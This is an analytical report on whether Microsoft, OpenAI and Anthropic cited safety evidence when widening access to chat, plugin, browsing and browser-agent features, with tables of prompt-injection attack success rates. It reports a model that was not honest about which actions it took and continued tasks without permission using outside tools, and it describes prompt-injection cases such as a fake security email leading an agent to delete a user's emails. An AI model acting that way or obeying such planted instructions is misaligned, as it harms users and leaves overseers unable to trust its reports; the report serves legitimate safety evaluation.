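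### Reasons for imposing limits

The companies were more forthcoming when they restricted access. They publicly explained at least eight limits, and four of those explanations concerned harmful or faulty behaviour:

- Microsoft used a waitlist for Bing Chat to discover how people might misuse it before a broader release.
- Microsoft capped Bing Chat sessions because long chats confused the model.
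- OpenAI started plugins, browsing and Code Interpreter with a small group, partly because of what its red team had found.
- OpenAI withdrew browsing because it could reproduce the full text of a page.

Three others concerned capacity: the GPT-4 message cap, the GPT-4 waitlist for developers, and the pause in new Plus subscriptions in November 2023. The eighth was Anthropic's decision to offer tool use only to selected partners, which it said was because the feature was still in early development.

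Microsoft's session cap could also count as a product-quality measure. In February 2023, Microsoft said the cap was meant to keep the model from getting confused. By April, it was listing the cap among its measures against potential harms, under the heading "Limiting conversational drift", although the cap still addressed the same fault.

Microsoft and OpenAI lifted all four limits without reporting that the risk had fallen. Microsoft cited adoption when it ended the waitlist. It raised the session cap six times, and the closest it came to reporting a finding was Mehdi's remark about "quality of experience". OpenAI gave no reason when it opened the three March features to all Plus subscribers. When it brought browsing back, it cited feedback and safeguards it had already described in March.

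#### Did OpenAI return to its March reasons?

OpenAI used its red team's four findings to justify a slow start for plugins in March 2023. When it opened access, it could have reported whether its safeguards worked.

OpenAI never cited safety evidence in its release notes. It came closest on 13 June, when it told developers that it had learned about tool safety from the plugin alpha. But that announcement was for a different product, function calling, and came 32 days after plugins had begun opening to all subscribers. Of the four findings, OpenAI mentioned only prompt injection again.

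On 6 July, OpenAI opened GPT-4 to paying developers and Code Interpreter to subscribers, announcing each separately. In the post for developers, OpenAI cited the chat format's lower risk of prompt injection as a reason to adopt that format, not as a reason to end the GPT-4 waitlist. OpenAI did not mention the sandbox in the Code Interpreter note, although in March it had called proper sandboxing its primary consideration for that feature.

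#### Why the reasons differ

This pattern can arise without bad faith. A company has to explain itself when it takes something away or makes people wait, because they complain, but few people demand an explanation for getting a feature they wanted.

One successful attack is enough to show that a risk exists and to justify a limit. Showing that the risk is acceptably low is harder, because a hundred failed attacks may only mean that the testers missed something. A company that publishes a low attack rate also gives critics a figure to quote when an attack later succeeds. Companies therefore have understandable reasons to say less when they open access, but customers end up knowing more about why a limit began than about why it ended.

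### Does silence mean there was no evidence?

The totals cover only what companies said, and a company may have good evidence that it doesn't mention. There are three main reasons not to infer much from a company's silence.

#### Launch notices are marketing

A launch notice is meant to get people to try a product, so a company may leave out test results that could put them off. Full posts are more likely than short notes to give a reason, and an announcement's length predicts this better than the feature's riskiness does. A one-line post about a cap is therefore weak evidence of how the company made its decision.

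But the objection doesn't explain why the longer posts gave other reasons. Microsoft's post of 4 May was long enough to cover image search, browser design and restaurant bookings. OpenAI's plugins post of March 2023 announced a product and included red-team findings, so companies can evidently put safety findings in promotional posts when they want to.

#### A quiet preview is evidence

If many people use a feature for months and nothing serious goes wrong, that is a reason to give more people access. The reason is stronger if the feature is used more often and if someone would notice a problem.

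A statistical rule of thumb says that if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. By 4 May 2023, people had held more than half a billion chats with Bing. If Microsoft had received no reports of a particular harm, and would have heard about every case, the rate of that harm would probably be below one in 170 million chats, which would be excellent safety evidence.

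The second assumption matters a great deal. If Microsoft would have heard about only one case in 10,000, the same lack of reports would be consistent with a rate of about one in 17,000, or 30,000 cases in half a billion chats. Microsoft had already overlooked complaints from users in India, so it could not safely assume that it heard about everything. Victims may also fail to notice some harms, such as an email summary leaking through a web address.

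The argument is weaker still for OpenAI's plugin alpha, which lasted 50 days and had a small, undisclosed number of users. Attackers also have little reason to target a feature that hardly anyone can use, so an alpha without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about attacks. Neither company claimed an incident-free preview in the announcements that widened access, and such a claim would have been false for Microsoft.

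#### The evidence may be somewhere else

This is the strongest of the three objections. Anthropic had published attack rates for computer use in a system card but left them out of the announcement that ended the beta, so anyone who read only the announcement would have wrongly concluded that no such figures existed. The 2023 steps therefore need checking against the other documents that were public at the time.

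### What was public when access widened in 2023

#### Microsoft's account of its review process

Microsoft had published a good deal about its methods before it ended the waitlist. According to Microsoft, its staff and OpenAI's began testing GPT-4 in late summer 2022 by trying to get harmful replies from the model without added safeguards. A separate team then attacked Bing Chat over several rounds before the preview. Other testers used it normally and looked for faults.

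Because such testing finds individual problems without showing how common they are, Microsoft also built a partly automated system for measuring them. For harmful content, it worked as follows:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies.
2. A second chatbot played the user and held simulated conversations with Bing based on the templates.
3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not, using guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists use.
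4. Staff refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's.
5. The labels produced a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft wrote that it updated these measurements each time the product or one of its safeguards changed. It counted the session cap as a safeguard, so every increase in the cap should have led to a new round of measurement. If Microsoft followed this procedure, it had relevant safety evidence before the waitlist ended and for most of the cap increases, depending on when the measurement system was ready.

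Microsoft published none of the scores. The closest the document comes to a result is a remark that Bing seemed more likely to make unsupported statements about calculations, financial figures, and precise dates or prices. That is useful advice for users, but it includes no rate. An outsider could learn how Microsoft measured harm, but not whether the scores were good or had improved between February and May.

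Microsoft could have published dated scores, as it did with its usage statistics, even if its daily changes to Bing would soon have made them out of date. The effect of one chat cap is also hard to measure if the next arrives within days. On 8 March, Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* first reported a cap of eight turns, then was updated because Microsoft had raised it to ten.

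The public record had improved little by October, five months after the waitlist ended, when Microsoft (2023) described its safety work to the UK government. The company explained that one of its measures, "groundedness", marks an answer as unsupported if the source text doesn't back it up, even when the answer is true. It also mentioned the detailed records it prepared for the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Its account of Bing Chat repeated the April description of red-teaming and measurement, again without scores. In July, Microsoft had promised an annual report on its responsible-AI work, but it had not yet published the first one.

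#### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI's main public safety document that spring was the GPT-4 system card, which described the model's risks and the testing behind its release. It was relevant to browsing and plugins, which used the same model. OpenAI cited the card in its plugins post when discussing overreliance, the risk that people trust a model's answers too much, and suggested that links to sources could help.

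However, OpenAI had already published the card when the plugin alpha began, so it contained nothing learned from alpha testers. It might have supported the decision to start an alpha, but it can't have been the missing evidence for the May opening, because by itself it could not show that seven weeks of testing had made a wider release safer.

#### Research on prompt injection

By May 2023, researchers had publicly demonstrated prompt injection against models that read web pages, and nobody had published a reliable defence. OpenAI's red team had already found the weakness in plugins, and Rehberger's attack soon confirmed that it was still there.

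The public evidence on this risk therefore favoured caution. The May opening wasn't necessarily wrong, since OpenAI could reasonably have judged that few people would suffer an attack, or that wider use would help it find defences. But there was no published evidence, in the release note or elsewhere, that the risk had fallen since March.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published results from its preview that would have let outsiders judge whether wider access was justified. Microsoft almost certainly had unpublished safety measurements when it opened Bing Chat to everyone, and OpenAI may well have had some for browsing and plugins.

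## When has a company justified wider access with safety evidence?

OpenAI credited safety work for allowing it to open access to GPT-3 in 2021 and to the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, both before it released any tool feature. It gave no measurements either time. Anthropic gave measurements for its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, when it began a pilot in August 2025 and at two of the five steps that followed. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model because of its safety tests.

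### GPT-3 and DALL·E 2

OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers since 2020, as VentureBeat reported, but they had to join a waitlist. OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021 and gave its reason in the announcement's subtitle: "Wider availability made possible by safety progress." It listed models that followed instructions better, a question-answering service meant to be more truthful, and a free filter for harmful content. Developers could now experiment at once, but OpenAI still reviewed their applications before they went live.

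OpenAI gave no figures to support these assurances, such as how much hateful text the filter caught or how often reviewers found misuse. The closest it came to a finding was that its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, which it gave as its reason for still banning adult content.

DALL·E 2 opened in more stages. OpenAI gave a preview to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April 2022 and began admitting 1,000 people a week in May. On 20 July it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waitlist over the coming weeks. It removed the waitlist 70 days later, on 28 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2* (2022). The timeline on OpenAI's live page now puts the preview in March, but the post's text and the timeline in an archived copy (OpenAI, 2022) both give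 April.

OpenAI wrote in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that learning from real-world use had let it improve its safety systems, "making wider availability possible today". It said it had made its filters "more robust" against requests for sexual and violent images and had built new ways to detect misuse. The post reports more than 1.5 million users, over 2 million images a day, and 100,000 people sharing their work in an online community, but it doesn't report how often the filters blocked the requests they were meant to stop.

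GPT-3 wrote text and DALL·E 2 made pictures, so neither was a tool feature. OpenAI worried mainly about what users would do with them, but a plugin can also harm a user who does nothing wrong. The waiting times are therefore a poor guide to how long a browser or a code sandbox should stay restricted. OpenAI's posts about the two products can still be compared with its later announcements, because the posts show what the company was willing to write when it let more people in.

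### Claude in Chrome, from 1,000 users to general availability

Claude in Chrome lets Claude read web pages, click and fill in forms in the user's own browser, which may already be logged in to email and other accounts. Anthropic began with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans. It chose them from a waitlist and asked for people whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

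The dates below up to December 2025 come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, and the last comes from the index of Anthropic's blog.

| Date | Who had access | Days after launch | Days after previous step | Attack success rate published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 0 | – | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | 21 | 21 | none |
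| 29 September 2025 | The rest of the Max waitlist | 34 | 13 | none |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers, in beta | 90 | 56 | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with (Opus 4.5) |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | 114 | 24 | none |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, generally available | 365 | 251 | 0% to 0.3% with safeguards |

The rates come from different tests, so the column does not show a steady fall from 11.2% to almost nothing.

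In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic wrote that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before general availability and wanted to get attack success rates "much closer to zero" before widening access. It didn't say how close, but this condition was still easier to check than OpenAI's 2023 promise to open plugins to more people "as we learn more".

Anthropic had admitted everyone on the Max waitlist within 34 days, when the latest published attack success rate was still 11.2%. The September release notes announced shortcuts, a new model and the ability to work across several tabs. Anthropic may have had better results by then, but it didn't publish them with either expansion.

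In November, Anthropic wrote in a post about prompt injection that improvements in robustness had "informed our decision" to move from research preview to beta. The release note from the same day mentions only "months of testing" and a list of features, so customers had to find the post on prompt injection to see the robustness figures.

In December, Anthropic opened the extension to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. According to VOI's *Anthropic Officially Brings Claude to Chrome to All Paying Users* (2025), it promoted a connection to its coding tool, the feature users had requested most. It could reasonably have relied on the November results instead, since they were only 24 days old.

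The last step removed the beta label but gave no new group access. An Anthropic help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, still describes the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser". The larger change let Claude take actions it judged safe without asking the user to approve each one. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic wrote that its defences against prompt injection gave it the confidence to make the release, and then presented test results. Safety evidence was therefore the leading reason for this step, which was not true of any of the 24 steps classified earlier.

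### How Anthropic built the tests

For the August 2025 test, Anthropic wrote 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email that appeared to come from an employer's security team asked for messages to be deleted and claimed no further confirmation was needed. Claude, which was sorting the inbox, deleted the user's emails. With the new safeguards, it identified the message as probable phishing and left the emails alone.

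All of these tests used the extension's experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude takes most actions without asking for approval. Ordinary users had more chances to catch a mistake, so in that respect the figures overstated their risk. Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, including form fields that are invisible to people and instructions hidden in a tab's title. Its safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero.

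The November test used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic counted only the attacks that Claude encountered, which excludes cases where Claude never opened the page containing the attack.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
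| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

This comparison is better than the one between Anthropic's first two sets of rates because the same attacker faced the old and new versions. Most of the gain came from the new safeguards, which cut the attack success rate with Sonnet 4 from 10.7% to 2.0%. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 under the old safeguards would have cut it only to 7.6%.

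Anthropic emphasized the result for Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the four models. Haiku 4.5, which had been the extension's default model since October, had the highest attack success rate with the improved safeguards.

A per-attempt success rate can understate the threat from a determined attacker. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. Real successes probably cluster in a few weak environments, so the true figure is likely lower. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

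### What happened when the attacks got harder

By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. The company therefore replaced the test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

Anthropic also ran the older Opus 4.5 on the new test. Attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Anthropic had reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards when it opened the beta.

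The two figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic had since changed the model's reasoning settings and the grading method, though it wrote that the new grading produced fewer false positives, which would tend to lower the rate. The difference in attacks probably explains most of the gap. The November safeguards worked well against techniques Anthropic already knew about but hardly at all against better ones. The 1.4% result was real, but customers could learn little from it about how the extension would fare against a skilled attacker.

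The newer models did much better on the harder test. Without safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded. With all the safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

These safeguards include what Anthropic calls probes, programs that screen what Claude reads, much like the classifiers for computer use. A separate classifier then compares Claude's next action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match. It can stop an attack that the probes missed, which may be why the combination did so much better than the November version.

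A result of zero is stronger evidence the more attacks Anthropic tried, but its written account of the August results doesn't give that number. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Bing Chat, no successes in 300 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 1%, and none in 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

#### What the tests leave out

These rates describe what happens once Claude encounters an attack. They don't show how often users encounter one, which matters just as much to the total number of people harmed. They also omit accidents with no attacker, such as Claude submitting a form with the wrong details.

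Anthropic said at the start that it was running the pilot partly because internal tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing. But the figures it later used to justify wider access came from internal tests, and it published no count of attacks on its pilot users. The pilot may well have helped indirectly, because Anthropic adds attacks found through real-world monitoring to the library it trains Claude on. Still, outsiders can't tell from the published rates whether the year of restricted access made the extension safer, or whether the same laboratory work would have done so without it.

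Two days before the pilot, Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". In Willison (2025), a blog post also titled *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, he nonetheless credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. The defences later improved a great deal, which addresses part of his objection, but the results cannot rule out that someone will find an attack that gets through.

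Anthropic also kept some limits on the extension. The company blocked financial sites during the pilot, and Claude now asks permission before opening them. On its help page, Anthropic says that Claude may not trade stocks, and advises people not to use the extension to manage financial accounts or medical information. This advice is more cautious than readers might expect from a success rate of zero.

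### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

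GPT-6.1 Astra was a model, not a tool feature, but exceeding instructions and misreporting actions matter most when a model has tools. If an agent does both, the user may not find out in time to undo the damage.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back makes its safety tests more credible, because it shows that a bad result can stop a release. But OpenAI's explanation, as reported, gave the direction of the results but no rates, so outsiders could not judge how far the model fell short or whether the threshold was appropriate. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that is dishonest about completed work is less useful to customers.

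Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI's decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same objection applies when a company decides to widen access. Anthropic designed the tests for its extension, ran them and decided what result was good enough.

OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier. Selected organisations got it first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had delayed that release for extra testing because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, and it limited the most powerful of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that internal and external tests had shown GPT-6 Astra to be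 significantly harder to talk out of its safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. So by 2026 OpenAI was again citing safety work when it released a model, this time with reference to test results.

OpenAI made the policy more general in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI wrote that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed. A model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release to customers.

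### Why these cases and not the launches of 2023?

Differences between companies are a poor explanation for when they cited safety evidence to justify wider access, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so consistently. OpenAI emphasized safety in 2021 and 2022, gave no reason when it made its main tool features more widely available in 2023, and cancelled a model over safety tests in 2026. Anthropic declared its computer-use tool generally available on 19 August 2026 without mentioning attack rates, but published attack rates for the browser extension seven days later.

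The kind of risk may help to explain why the GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 posts cited safety evidence, since a company can point to a better content filter more easily than to a cure for prompt injection. But it does not explain why Anthropic published a success rate for prompt injection attacks and OpenAI did not. The attack that stole a user's email through ChatGPT plugins in May 2023 and the one that deleted a user's emails in Anthropic's tests both relied on hidden or deceptive instructions in something the model read.

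Competition makes caution harder and probably had some effect on the 2023 launches, but it didn't prevent caution in two later cases. In August 2025, Anthropic noted that other companies' browser agents were already appearing, but it still limited its own to 1,000 people and published an unflattering 11.2% success rate for prompt-injection attacks against it. A year later, OpenAI paused some of its model work days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing for expected stock-market listings at the time.

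A company can justify wider access more easily with a test that yields a number. Anthropic could report that attacks succeeded half as often as before without claiming that the product was safe. OpenAI's red team in 2023 produced a list of things that could go wrong, and it is hard to show progress against a list. The company also has to publish the number, and Microsoft never published its harm scores for Bing Chat.

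Anthropic launched computer use in 2024 without publishing any measurement of prompt injection. When it launched the extension, it published a success rate for prompt injection attacks and wrote that the rate had to fall. Anyone following the extension would then have asked for the next figure. This may be why Anthropic continued to publish figures, although it skipped them at three of the five later steps, and two products are limited evidence.

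However, the starting figure does not explain who got access. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the extension, with its new safeguards, resisted attacks better than computer use did. At the time, it limited the extension to 1,000 people, while computer use was already open to any developer.
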